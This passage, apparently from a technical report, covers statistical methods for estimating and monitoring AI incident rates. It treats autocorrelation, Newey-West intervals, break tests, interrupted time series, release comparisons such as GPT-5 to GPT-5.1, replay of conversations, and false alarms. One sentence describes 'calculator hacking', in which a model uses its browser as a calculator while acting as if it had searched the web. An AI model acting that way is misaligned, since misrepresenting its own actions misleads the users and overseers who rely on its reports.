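With S = 10 and a multiplier of 1.96, the interval is 50 ± 12, or 38 to 62, which contains neither the old rate of 35 nor the current rate of 65. With the fixed-b critical value, the interval is 34.5 to 65.5, which barely includes both rates, and only because the jump came halfway through. If the jump had come after week 39, the average would be 42.5 and the fixed-b interval would run from 29.7 to 55.3, well short of the current rate. Widening the interval doesn't really solve the problem, because the rate was not 50 in any week.

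### Slow drift

In a random walk, each week's rate equals the previous week's rate plus a random change. Nothing pulls the rate back towards a fixed level, so the series has no long-run mean. An incident rate could behave roughly like this if gradual changes in the mix of users accumulated, for instance as new groups took up the product.

Unlike a random walk, a first-order autoregression with a coefficient just below 1 has a long-run mean, but it is almost as hard to handle. *HAC Corrections for Strongly Autocorrelated Time Series* (Müller, 2014) addresses series of this kind. Suppose the actual rate has a standard deviation of 15 and a coefficient of 0.98, so half of any deviation from the mean remains after 34 weeks. Ignoring sampling error, the true standard error of a 52-week average is 12.8. The Newey-West variance estimate with S = 10 averages only 5% of the correct value, which corresponds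 to a standard error of 2.9. Even with the fixed-b critical value of 2.54, the 95% interval covers the long-run mean only about 43% of the time.

The estimate is so low mainly because subtracting the 52-week average removes most of the slow movement. The faster movement that remains gives little information about how far the whole year was from normal.

### Why thirty weeks cannot separate a jump from drift

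The Newey-West calculation uses only the weekly rates, so it gives the same standard error whether a jump or a drift produced them. If the rate jumped, that standard error is too large for the noise around the two levels, but if the rate drifted, it is too small. The developer would have to know which happened, and the autocorrelations do little to distinguish a jump from a drift.

Take two series of 30 weeks. In one, the actual rate jumps by 30 per 100,000 after week 15. In the other, it follows a random walk with weekly steps of standard deviation 6.7, chosen so that its movement around the sample average has the same variance of 225. Add sampling error with a standard deviation of 22, as for sexual content in the GPT-5 sample. The expected autocorrelations of the measured rates are approximately as follows:

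| Lag in weeks | Jump after week 15 | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 12 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

The chance error in each estimated autocorrelation is about 0.18, several times the largest difference in the table. Splitting the series in half doesn't make a random walk much easier to distinguish from a jump. Within each half, the expected autocorrelation at one week is about 0.13 for the random walk and 0 for the jump, with a chance error of 0.26. Grading many more responses each week would help, because it would reduce the sampling error and a jump would then appear as a single large change between two weeks.

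Formal tests have the same difficulty. The Dickey-Fuller test starts from the assumption that the series is a random walk and rejects it if the estimated autoregressive coefficient is low enough. According to the standard tables, for about 30 weeks the coefficient must be below roughly 0.58. The KPSS test, named after the initials of its four authors, starts from the opposite assumption. It adds up the deviations from the average week by week, squares these running totals, and computes

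(sum of the squared running totals)/(T² × Ω̂).

It rejects stationarity at the 5% level if this ratio exceeds 0.463.

A cleaner 30-week series jumps from 35 to 65 after week 15, with noise of standard deviation 10. Its expected coefficient is about 0.62, so the Dickey-Fuller test typically fails to reject a random walk. With S = 8, the KPSS ratio is about 0.41, so that test typically fails to reject stationarity. A larger jump doesn't help, because the ratio only approaches 0.42. With S = 3, the ratio is 0.81 and the test rejects stationarity, but with so few lags it would also reject many stationary series in which incidents come in long runs.

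Sampling error can cause the opposite error, in which the Dickey-Fuller test rejects a random walk even though the actual rate follows one. In the noisy random walk from the table, the estimated coefficient would be near 0.27, so the basic test would reject. Versions with extra lags reduce this problem, but they have less power in a short series.

### The dispute over long lags

Econometricians disagree about how many lags to use when a series may not be stationary. Those who favor many lags cite persistence in the series. In the simulations described earlier, Lazarus and colleagues found fewer false rejections with a larger S and fixed-b critical values. But their theory, like Kiefer and Vogelsang's, assumes a stationary series.

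Casini (2021), in *The Fixed-b Limiting Distribution and the ERP of HAR Tests Under Nonstationarity*, shows that if the variance or autocorrelation changes over time, even if the mean stays constant, the unknown long-run variance no longer cancels when the estimation error is divided by its standard error. The correct critical value then depends on how the variance changed, and the usual one is wrong however long the series is.

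Casini's remedy is to estimate the changing variance and simulate a new critical value for each data set. The simulations in the paper test a mean in series of 250 and 500 observations, with S between a quarter of the series length and all of it. A correct test would reject the true mean 5% of the time:

| Series | Normal critical value | Usual fixed-b value | Simulated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation changes over time | 6.6–18.7% | 1.5–2.8% | 3.9–4.7% |
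| Stationary, coefficient 0.9 | 10.9–22.2% | 5.6–7.1% | 6.0–7.9% |

The usual fixed-b values therefore reject too rarely when the autocorrelation changes, which makes the intervals wider than necessary, but they are close to correct in a stationary but persistent series. In one of the designs with changing autocorrelation, using the simulated values instead increased power by roughly 10% with 250 observations and 15% with 500. For incident rates, the extra width is tolerable compared with intervals that are far too narrow. The theorem also covers only cases where S is a fixed share of the series length. As Casini acknowledges, Lazarus and colleagues recommend a share that shrinks as the series grows. For 52 weeks it is 19%, below the range in the table.

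Changes in the mean are more damaging. Casini and colleagues point out that true autocovariances fade at long lags while the addition from a jump does not, so the long lags contain little else. They demonstrate the consequences with a test that compares the average errors of two forecasts over 200 periods. In one design, the second forecast went wrong for about 20 periods because one of its inputs jumped, and the size of the jump varied. A larger jump should make the difference easier to detect. The rejection rates were as follows:

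| Variance estimator | Jump of 0.5 | Jump of 2 | Jump of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newey-West, textbook rule | 30% | 61% | 78% |
| Newey-West, S equal to the series length | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Equal-weighted cosine | 27% | 5% | 0% |
| Double-kernel | 55% | 99.7% | 100% |

When the input moved gradually instead of jumping, the textbook version also failed, with a rejection rate of 8% at the largest size.

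A simple test for a change in an incident rate has the same weakness. In the 52-week example, the averages of the two halves differ by 30. If the developer computes Ω̂ with S = 10 from deviations around the overall average of 50, the standard error of this difference is 12.2, and the ratio of the difference to its standard error is 2.5. A larger jump would hardly raise this ratio, which can't exceed about 2.53, because the standard error grows with the jump. If the developer uses deviations from each half's own average instead, the standard error is 2.8 and the ratio is 10.8.

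The double-kernel estimator applies this idea without knowing the date of the jump. It works in three steps:

1. Move a window along the series and compute autocovariances within it, using deviations from the window's own average.
2. Average these local autocovariances over time, separately for each lag.
3. Combine the lags with declining weights, as Newey-West does.

A jump then affects only the windows that contain it, and their share of the total falls as the series gets longer.

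In *Prewhitened Long-Run Variance Estimation Robust to Nonstationarity*, Casini and Perron (2021) add prewhitening to this estimator and fit a separate autoregression to each block of the series. One autoregression for the whole series would be unreliable, because a jump pushes its coefficient towards 1. In the 52-week example the coefficient is 0.65, and prewhitening multiplies the variance of the prediction errors by 1/(1 − 0.65)², or about 8. If the jump were twice as large, the coefficient would be 0.85 and the multiplier about 43.

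In simulated series of 200 observations with a constant mean, the prewhitened double-kernel tests were fairly accurate. Casini and colleagues report false rejection rates of 4.5% to 5.8% in two designs where the autocorrelation changed over time. The textbook Newey-West test rejected the true mean 20.9% and 13.3% of the time, and Newey-West with S equal to the series length almost never rejected it. It is less clear how conservative the long-lag tests are, because they rejected 0.0% of the time in the second design, whereas Casini reports about 1.6% for a broadly similar one.

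These results don't show that the double-kernel estimator is a safe default for weekly incident rates. The simulations used a window length of T^0.6, which is about 11 weeks for a 52-week series. If the actual rate has an autoregressive coefficient of 0.7, subtracting an 11-week average removes about 39% of its variance, mostly the slow movement that contributes most to the long-run variance. Prewhitening is meant to restore some of this, but it would have to work from blocks of about 11 weeks. The theory also excludes random walks.

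The estimator also does not give an interval for the current rate. Even if it worked perfectly on the series with the mid-year jump, its standard error of about 1.4 would apply to the average of the two levels, which is 50, while the current rate is 65.

Developers have an advantage over economists because they know when they changed the product. They can split the series at those dates and use the longer S with fixed-b critical values inside each segment. Splitting removes the jumps that distort the autocovariances at long lags, and the longer S still accounts for incidents that come in runs. Gradual changes and unrecorded jumps would remain a problem.

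### The checks in order

Before looking at the rates, the developer should list every dated change that could have affected them, including changes to the model version, system prompt, safeguards, tools and connectors, grader, and sampling. Williams and colleagues mention that privacy updates can change which conversations are available, which would shift a measured rate even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. The list should come first because almost any bump in a chart will have some product change near it, so a developer who starts from the chart could find an apparent explanation for almost any bump.

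The next step is to plot the weekly rates with binomial error bars and mark the dates from the log. A jump is easier to see in a plot of the running total of deviations from the average. In the 52-week example, this total forms a V, falling by about 15 a week to around −390 in week 26 and then climbing back to zero. Independent noise alone would typically leave it within about 36 of zero in week 26. A drifting series usually gives a more rounded curve or several turns, although a random walk can also produce a convincing V in 30 weeks.

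If the log contains a major change, such as a new model or a rewritten system prompt, the developer should start a new segment there even if the plot shows no shift. Finding no significant difference between the two sides doesn't justify merging them, because the test has too little power in a short series. A team that makes minor changes often, such as weekly prompt edits, can't start a new segment each time and has to treat the edits as part of the system's ordinary variation. The interval then describes a system that its developer keeps adjusting in the same way, which is worth stating in the report.

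A break test looks for jumps missing from the log. For every date except those in the first and last 15% of the series, it computes the difference between the averages before and after that date and divides it by its standard error. The largest ratio is the test statistic. Because the test searches over many dates, the 5% critical value is about 2.95 instead of 1.96. The standard error should come from deviations within the two segments, for the reason given above. A drifting series nearly always contains some date at which the averages before and after differ, so the test will report jumps that never happened.

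Its power is also low. For the sexual-content rate of 69.4 per 100,000 in the GPT-5 sample, a jump halfway through the series would need to be about this large for an 80% chance of detection:

| Series | Date known | Date unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 14 weeks, sampling error only | 33 | 45 |
| 52 weeks, sampling error only | 17 | 23 |
| 52 weeks, with real movement as well | 31 | 41 |

The last row adds the movement assumed earlier, with a standard deviation of 15 and a coefficient of 0.7. All three rows are calculated as if the size of the noise were known, so the true requirements are somewhat higher. The rate in this category changed by only 16 per 100,000 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, so a break test that finds nothing in 14 weeks is poor evidence that the rate was stable.

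**Seasonal terms.** Cycles of known length can go into the regression as explanatory variables. For a yearly cycle in weekly data, these are cos(2πt/52) and sin(2πt/52). Holiday weeks can have their own variable. Suppose a yearly cycle moves the rate by up to 15 per 100,000 in each direction, with the same independent noise of 10. Over exactly 52 weeks, the cycle cancels out of the average, but it still raises the Newey-West standard error from 1.4 to about 4.5. Adding the two terms removes most of this increase.

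Because 26 weeks cover only half of the yearly cycle, its highs and lows do not cancel, and it can shift the average by as much as 9.5. A regression cannot reliably correct for this, because half a cycle looks much like a trend or a level shift. A developer needs at least two years of data to see whether a pattern repeats, so seasonal terms are rarely an option for a single model. A series that spans several models can cover enough time, but the regression must then also include terms for the jumps between models.

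**Re-estimation by segment.** Finally, the developer should recompute the average, the autocorrelations and the interval for each segment. In the example with the mid-year jump, each half has 26 weeks, for which the rule gives S = 7 and a critical value of 2.78. The standard error is 10/√26 = 1.96, so the interval for the current rate is 65 ± 5.5. This interval is about a third as wide as the one for the whole year, and it is centred on the average since the jump.

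The autocorrelation within segments is informative if the sampling error is small. It should fall from 0.65 to about zero if the jump was the only problem. If it stays high, the rate is probably also drifting, and the interval for the segment may be much too narrow. A segment also needs extra caution if its starting date came from a break test, because the test picks the date that makes the two sides look most different and the usual formula doesn't account for that choice.

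Splitting the series often leaves a current segment of only a few weeks. Four weekly rates, for example, are too few to estimate how the rate varies over months, so a Newey-West interval for the long-run rate would depend almost entirely on assumptions. The developer can still report the binomial interval, labelled as an interval for the rate in those four weeks.

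## Estimating how much a release changed the rate

A model release may shift the level of the incident rate at a known date, and the developer usually wants to know by how much. The simplest estimate is the average rate after the release minus the average rate before it. Its standard error has to allow for autocorrelation on both sides of the release, and one side often has only a few weeks of data. Public health researchers face the same problem when they study a new vaccine or hospital policy. They call the design an interrupted time series, meaning a series of regular measurements before and after an event with a known date, and they have tested the usual methods on series as short as a model's deployment.

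### A regression with a step

The basic model is

rate in week t = α + δDₜ + error,

where Dₜ is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards. Ordinary least squares makes α the average rate before the release and δ the difference between the two averages. Any Newey-West command gives the standard error of δ. By hand, with T₀ weeks before the release and T₁ after it, the calculation is as follows:

1. Subtract from each weekly rate the average for its own side of the release.
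2. Divide the results by −T₀ before the release and by T₁ after it, and call these values cₜ.
3. Add up the squares of the cₜ. For each lag j from 1 to S − 1, add 2(1 − j/S) times the sum of cₜcₜ₋ⱼ. The total is the variance of δ.

The fixed-b critical values for a mean are not exact here, because the theory behind them assumes explanatory variables that behave the same way throughout the series, while a step variable changes at the release. A developer can find the correct critical value with the same kind of simulation as for a mean, by simulating series with the same T₀ and T₁ as the data and calculating the estimated step instead of the average.

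If the rate was already falling, the two averages differ even if the release changed nothing. With 14 weeks before a release and 4 after it, the midpoints of the two periods are nine weeks apart, so a steady fall of 1 per 100,000 a week produces an apparent change of −9. The usual remedy is to add trends. The model that Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, tested is

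rate in week t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − release week)Dₜ + error.

Here β₁ is the trend before the release, β₂ the jump at the release and β₃ the change in trend. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* recommends counting time from the event. If an analyst instead uses tDₜ as the last term, β₂ becomes the gap between the two fitted lines at week 0. For a rate that is flat until a release in week 15 and then falls by 2 a week, this mistake adds 30 to the estimated jump.

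Adding a trend to the model makes the estimate of the jump less precise. With 14 weeks before the release, 4 weeks after it and independent errors, the standard error of the jump is 44% larger with a single shared trend than with a plain step, and 78% larger with separate trends. With two long periods of equal length, either kind of trend doubles it. When there are only a few weeks after the release, it makes sense to use the plain step as the main estimate and a shared trend as a check. The developer should make this choice before seeing the rates.

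For rare incidents, the Poisson regression on weekly counts can include the same step variable. Exponentiating the step's coefficient gives the ratio of the new rate to the old one.

### Staged rollouts and simultaneous changes

Developers often give a new model to a small share of users first. If the new model handles a share s of a week's traffic, and that traffic resembles the rest, the expected rate is the old rate plus sδ. The developer can therefore set Dₜ to each week's share, say 0.1, then 0.5, then 1, and the regression still estimates the full change δ. The estimate will be wrong if early users differ from later ones, for example because paying subscribers get the model first.

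Another option is to leave the rollout out of the comparison. *In praise of Prais-Winsten* (Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues, 2023) estimates the impact of a pneumococcal vaccine in Kenya and gives the three months of the rollout their own indicator variable, so that these months do not affect the estimate. *Impact of pharmaceutical policy interventions on utilization of antipsychotic medicines* describes a study that dropped the four months before each policy, in case people reacted early, and found similar results with those months included.

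For weekly rates, including a separate indicator for each rollout week works better than deleting the rows. Both methods give the same estimate of δ, but the indicators keep the rollout weeks in the series with residuals of zero, so Newey-West still pairs the remaining weeks at the correct lags.

Changes made on the same day as the release are harder to handle. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis of Count Data with Nuisance Interruptions* (Stockton, Kahn and colleagues, 2026) points out that when another event coincides with the intervention, we cannot separate the two effects from the data. If a developer rewrites the system prompt on release day, δ is the combined effect of the new model and the new prompt.

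An earlier change can have its own term in the regression. Stockton and colleagues estimated the effect of the 2021 Texas ban on abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy, using a series that the COVID-19 pandemic had already disturbed. They considered 14 forms for the pandemic's effect, including no effect, a lasting step, a change in slope and a pulse that fades away, and weighted the models by how well each predicted data from before the ban. For incident rates, a new safeguard could be modeled as a step and a jailbreak outbreak as a pulse. However, a dozen weeks of data before the release is rarely enough to estimate more than one such term.

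They also describe a check in which the analyst picks a fictional intervention date before the real one and estimates the change there, using only data from before the real intervention. A clear change at the fictional date suggests that the series changes without an intervention in ways the model does not allow for. Finding no change is weak reassurance in a short series, because the estimate there also has a wide interval.

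### Other ways to allow for autocorrelation

The main alternatives to Newey-West use an explicit model of how errors carry over from one week to the next.

The Prais-Winsten method starts with the residuals of an ordinary regression and estimates what share of each week's error carries over to the next. If the share is 0.4, the method subtracts 0.4 times the previous week's value from each rate and each explanatory variable, which leaves errors that are roughly independent. The first week has no earlier week to subtract, so its values are multiplied by √(1 − 0.4²) instead. The analyst fits the regression to the transformed data and repeats the process until the share stops changing.

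Residuals are usually less correlated than the true errors, because the fitted lines follow some of the errors' movement. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) reduces the resulting bias in the estimated autocorrelation by using combinations of the data that do not depend on the regression coefficients. Analysts can combine REML with the Satterthwaite adjustment, which replaces 1.96 with a multiplier from a t distribution. This distribution has fewer degrees of freedom when the standard error is less certain, which makes the interval wider.

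Autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) models are more flexible because each error can depend on several earlier errors and several earlier random shocks. Analysts often choose the number of terms with a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms.

### How the methods perform in short series

Turner and colleagues simulated 800 scenarios with 10,000 datasets each. The series had between 6 and 100 points, with the event always in the middle, and the errors followed a first-order autoregression with a coefficient between 0 and 0.8. Every method estimated the jump correctly on average, but the confidence intervals were generally too narrow.

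The Newey-West intervals in that study used a last lag of 1, or S = 2. Their coverage was below 90% in all but the longest series with autocorrelation below 0.4. A last lag of 1 corrects very little for autocorrelation, since at an autocorrelation of 0.6, a Newey-West sum with S = 2 includes only 40% of the long-run variance.

In very short series, every method underestimated the autocorrelation, and the estimates were often negative. Correcting for a negative estimate could make the intervals narrower. Turner and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary least squares with no correction for series with fewer than about 12 points. They recommend REML for longer series, and at least 24 points for any new study. With 24 points, REML with the Satterthwaite adjustment came close to 95% coverage for autocorrelations up to 0.6. In autocorrelated series of more than 30 points, its coverage exceeded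 95%, but it had less power.

Many analysts first test for autocorrelation and correct for it only if the test finds some. They usually use the Durbin-Watson test, which divides the sum of squared changes between successive residuals by the sum of squared residuals. A ratio near 2 suggests no autocorrelation, and a lower ratio suggests positive autocorrelation. In 48-point series with an autocorrelation of 0.2, the test detected the autocorrelation 7% of the time, wrongly indicated none 63% of the time and was inconclusive in the rest. Even with an autocorrelation of 0.8, it detected the autocorrelation in only 26% of 24-point series.

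Turner and colleagues also reanalysed a hospital's infection rates for the 10 months before and the 24 months after it began cleaning rooms with bleach. The Newey-West interval for the immediate change ran from a fall of 0.71 to a fall of 0.17 infections per 1,000 patient-days (p = 0.002). With REML and the Satterthwaite adjustment, the interval ran from a fall of 0.82 to a rise of 0.09 (p = 0.095).

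Bottomley and colleagues tested series of 20, 50, 100 and 300 points under 20 patterns of autocorrelation, each lasting at most three periods. They fitted a step and a shared trend. For Newey-West they chose the lags with West and Newey's automatic rule, using the R function that prewhitens by default. The average coverage of the 95% intervals was as follows:

| Method | All lengths | 20 or 50 points |
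|---|---|---|
| Prais-Winsten | 92.2% | 88.0% |
| ARMA, terms chosen from the data | 88.3% | 80.8% |
| Newey-West | 82.9% | 74.3% |
| Ordinary least squares | 81.3% | 84.3% |

In the short series, Newey-West did worse than no correction. The simple Prais-Winsten model did best, although it was not the model that had generated the errors. The true model has three autocorrelation parameters, and when it was fitted by ordinary maximum likelihood, its confidence intervals contained the true value only 65.2% of the time in the short series. The uncertainty from estimating the extra parameters evidently did more harm than using a slightly wrong model. REML with a small-sample correction largely restored the true model's coverage, but it reduced power from 42% to 33% in 50-point series without autocorrelation.

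The choice of method can matter even in a long series. The Kenyan data cover 104 months before the vaccine and 51 after its introduction began. All four methods put the reduction in severe childhood pneumonia at 26% to 28%, but with different intervals:

| Method | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 11.5% to 39.8% |
| Newey-West, last lag 9 | 6.4% to 43.1% |
| ARMA | 5.1% to 45.2% |
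| Prais-Winsten | −2.2% to 47.0% |

Bottomley and colleagues say that it is not obvious which interval is the most appropriate. Only the Prais-Winsten interval includes no effect.

Different statistical methods often lead to different conclusions about the same series. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed 190 published series with a median of 41 points. Prais-Winsten and REML led to different conclusions about whether the jump was statistically significant in 3% of the series. For Newey-West with one lag and REML with the Satterthwaite adjustment, the figure was 21%, nearly always because only the Newey-West result was significant. Real data can't show which method was right, but they do show how often an analyst could change the result by choosing a different method. Turner and colleagues recommend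 choosing the method in advance, yet none of the 200 studies in their original sample reported a published protocol.

*Beta Regression with Autoregressive Errors for Interrupted Time Series Analysis* (Linden, 2026) simulates outcomes that are closer to incident rates in one respect, because they are proportions, but it tests only the change in trend. In series of 100 points with strongly persistent errors, a logit model with Newey-West standard errors had coverage of 43% in one design (last lag of 2) and 35% in another (last lag of 3). Beta regression, which models the proportion and its autocorrelation together, reached 68% and 57%. It can't handle a rate of exactly zero, so it is unsuitable for categories with incident-free weeks.

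None of these studies tested Newey-West with S = 1.3T^(1/2) and fixed-b critical values, so their low coverage figures for Newey-West are partly due to short lags and small critical values. Prais-Winsten may also perform worse on incident rates than it did in these studies. In the earlier sexual-content example, sampling error reduces the measured autocorrelation at one week to 0.22. With that value, the first-order model that Prais-Winsten uses implies a long-run variance of 1.6 times the variance of a single week, when the correct figure is 2.5 times. A 95% interval for a long-run mean would then have only about 88% coverage, even in a long series.

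### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1

Williams and colleagues measured 69.4 responses with disallowed sexual content per 100,000 under GPT-5 and 53.0 under GPT-5.1, in samples of about 200,000 conversations each. The binomial standard errors are 5.9 and 5.1, so the standard error of the difference is √(5.9² + 5.1²) = 7.8. The change is therefore −16.4 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from about −32 to −1.

This interval is correct for the difference between the two sampling windows. To attribute the difference to the release, the developer also has to allow for the ordinary movement of the rate from week to week, since 4 weeks of GPT-5.1 might have been unusually quiet and 14 weeks of GPT-5 unusually busy. The published figures do not reveal how large this movement is. The following calculation simply assumes a standard deviation of 15 per 100,000 and an autocorrelation of 0.7 from one week to the next,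 as in the earlier examples:

| Source of uncertainty | Contribution to the variance of the change |
|---|---|
| Sampling error, GPT-5 | 35 |
| Sampling error, GPT-5.1 | 26 |
| Weekly movement over 14 weeks of GPT-5 | 73 |
| Weekly movement over 4 weeks of GPT-5.1 | 153 |
| Total | 287 |

The standard error is √287 = 16.9, and the interval runs from about −50 to +17. More than half of the variance comes from having only four weeks of data on GPT-5.1.

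The calculation assumes that the rate's fluctuations before the release are unrelated to those after it. If a busy spell carries over from one model to the next, it raises both rates, so part of it cancels out of the difference and the interval is about −47 to +14.

Other assumptions give these intervals:

| Standard deviation of weekly movement | Autocorrelation 0.3 | Autocorrelation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
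| 5 | −33 to +0.5 | −35 to +2 |
| 10 | −37 to +4 | −41 to +9 |
| 15 | −42 to +10 | −50 to +17 |

If the underlying rate varies from week to week with an autocorrelation of 0.7, a standard deviation of 3 per 100,000 is enough for the interval to reach zero. That is about 4% of GPT-5's rate, and the weekly samples are far too small to rule it out, since their sampling error alone has a standard deviation of 22 per 100,000 for GPT-5. The data are therefore compatible with a real improvement, but they don't establish that the release caused one.

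Newey-West cannot replace the assumption here. For 18 weeks the rule gives S = 6. Under the assumed movement, the Newey-West variance of the step would average about 55 instead of the correct 287, which gives a standard error of 7.4, even smaller than the binomial one. The estimate is too low mainly because subtracting a four-week average removes most of the movement in those four weeks. A larger critical value can't reliably make up for an estimate this far off.

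The other methods have too little data as well. Eighteen weeks is less than the recommended 24, and the simulations by Turner and colleagues had equal numbers of points before and after the event. *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* (Linden, 2025) found that a change must be larger to be detected when the series is short or the event is near either end. Even with independent errors of constant variance, a 14–4 split gives a standard error 20% larger than a 9–9 split.

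A developer in this position should report the binomial interval as an interval for the difference between the two windows, and beside it a second interval that includes a stated assumption about how much the rate varies from week to week. Estimating that variation from an older model's longer series would be better than inventing a figure.

### Running both models at the same time

Grading more responses can narrow the interval for a before-and-after comparison only so far. In the example, week-to-week changes in the rate would leave a half-width of 29 per 100,000 even if the developer graded every response. Running the old and new models in the same weeks removes most of this variation from the comparison, because a news story or school holiday affects both models.

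The best way to estimate how much a release changed the rate is to assign users to the two models at random, so that the groups differ only by chance, apart from the model they use. If both models in the example had run side by side with 200,000 graded responses each, the binomial interval of −32 to −1 would have been a fair estimate of the model's effect during those weeks. Grading more responses would also have helped, because a developer needs about 360,000 from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

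A staged rollout already provides the two groups if the developer chooses the early users at random and records which model wrote each response. After the full release, the developer can keep a few per cent of users on the old model for some weeks. The small group need not limit precision, because the developer can grade as many responses from it as from the large group.

Randomising users is better than randomising single responses. Otherwise a conversation may contain earlier turns from both models, and the two groups no longer show how each model behaves by itself. If some users contribute several responses, the standard error should be clustered by user.

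A change that affects both rates cancels completely out of their difference only if it adds the same amount to each. If a change of topic raises both rates by 22%, it adds 15.3 to a rate of 69.4 and 11.7 to a rate of 53.0, so the difference grows by 3.6. The ratio of the two rates would not change, so it is worth reporting too. With many weeks of data, the developer can compute the difference or ratio for each week and apply Newey-West to that series.

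Random assignment has limits too. People who write jailbreaks mostly target the model that most users have, so a new model with 5% of the traffic may look safer than it will after the full release. Users also learn over time what a new model will do, and a short experiment ends before they have learned it.

Without random assignment, a developer can use a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison series, taken from another model or product, from the change at the release. This works well only if the same events affect both series. If their weekly movements have equal variance and correlation r, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − r) times that of one series, so subtracting reduces the variance only if r is above 0.5. Subtracting also adds the comparison series' sampling error.

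Autocorrelation remains a problem in this design. In *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors* (Linden, 2026), each simulation has one treated series and four comparison series. With strongly persistent errors, Newey-West coverage for the change in trend fell from about 80% at 10 periods to between 45% and 50% at 100, while Prais-Winsten coverage stayed at about 90% or above. Linden concludes that the choice of lags does not explain the low Newey-West coverage, because fitting one lag instead of two made little difference. But both are far fewer than the 12 lags that S = 1.3T^(1/2) gives for 100 periods, so the comparison doesn't show whether a larger S would improve coverage.

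### Replaying the same conversations through both models

A developer can also hold the conversations fixed and change only the model. In deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues tested, the developer draws random conversations from recent traffic, removes the last response from each and has the new model write another. Replaying the same conversations through the old model compares the two on the same mix of users and topics. The developer can do this before the release, when there is no production data for the new model.

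Pairing can also reduce the sampling error. Only conversations in which exactly one model fails affect the estimated difference. Suppose that, per 100,000 conversations, the old model fails on 69.4, the new one fails on 53.0, and both fail on 30. The variance then depends on the remaining 39.4 + 23.0 = 62.4 instead of 122.4. With 200,000 conversations, the standard error falls from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000.

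The GPT-6 Astra card reports 34 flags, against 73 for the previous model on the same tasks. It does not give the number of tasks that both models failed, but if the tasks are independent, the standard error of the difference is at most √(34 + 73) = 10.3 flags. The 95% interval for the reduction of 39 flags is therefore no wider than 19 to 59.

Such an interval covers only sampling error. A larger concern is how well replayed conversations predict what happens in production. Across all 20 categories, the replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 84% of cases where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, which is larger than the factor of 1.3 by which sexual content fell from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

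For that release, the replay predicted a rise in sexual content from 58.4 to 65.0 per 100,000, while the production rate fell. It also got the direction wrong for this category at the next two releases:

| Release | Replay, per 100,000 | Production, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 58.4 to 65.0 | 69.4 to 53.0 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 56.2 to 37.8 | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 100.3 to 92.1 | 88.7 to 110.2 |

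Sexual content is an unusually bad case for the replay. Across nine categories of disallowed content and three releases, the replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 20 of 27 comparisons. It was right in 12 of the 13 comparisons where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, missing only the rise in sexual content under GPT-5.2.

A forecast of the production rate can be wrong even when the estimate of the model's effect is right, because production rates also reflect changes in traffic and system prompts between the two windows, which the replay deliberately leaves out. Williams and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same model. Any gap between that result and the production rate comes from the replay environment, because the model and the traffic are the same.

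The environment caused most of the largest errors. The worst was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The production rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between its sampling pipeline and the one in production, which it has since fixed.

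An environment error that changes both models' rates by the same factor cancels out of their ratio. But a new model may respond differently to a missing tool or setting, and then the error does not cancel. Tool results are especially hard to reproduce because they depend on files and services that change over time. In tests on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, another model imitated the tools. When that model had the original session, the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services, a GPT-5.4-based judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the judge made that mistake 11.6% of the time.

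Replay also covers only the next response, so it leaves out how users react to the new model, including any attempts to find jailbreaks for it. Random assignment after the release captures at least the early reactions, so a developer can use replay to predict the change and random assignment to check the prediction.

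## Checking the rate every week without too many false alarms

A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time if the developer computes it once, on a date chosen in advance. But a developer who monitors a model computes a new interval every week and investigates whenever the usual rate lies outside it. Each check then has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one during a year is much higher.

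### How false alarms add up

If 52 weekly checks are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

This figure assumes that each check uses only the latest week's data. Checks that share data tend to be wrong together, which lowers the chance that any of them is wrong. For independent weeks with a known variance, the figures are as follows:

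| What the developer checks each week | Chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks |
|---|---|
| The latest week | 93% |
| The average of the latest eight weeks | about 50% |
| The average of all weeks so far | about 32% |

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrate the problem on simulated yes-or-no outcomes. They computed an ordinary lower bound with a 10% error rate at up to 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000. The bound was wrong about 10% of the time at any single size, but the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

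False alarms become even more common if the developer ignores autocorrelation. In the earlier sexual-content example, the formula for independent weeks understates the standard error of a long average by a factor of 1.6. Each check of that average then has a 21% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%.

Checking more categories also produces more false alarms. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories, and checking each one weekly at the 5% level gives an average of one false alarm a week, or 52 a year, whether or not the categories are related. If they are independent, 64% of weeks have at least one false alarm. If their rates tend to rise and fall together, fewer weeks have a false alarm, but those weeks often have several.

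### The mean, next week's rate and a change

A Newey-West interval is a range for the long-run incident rate, so predicting next week's rate requires a wider interval, called a prediction interval.

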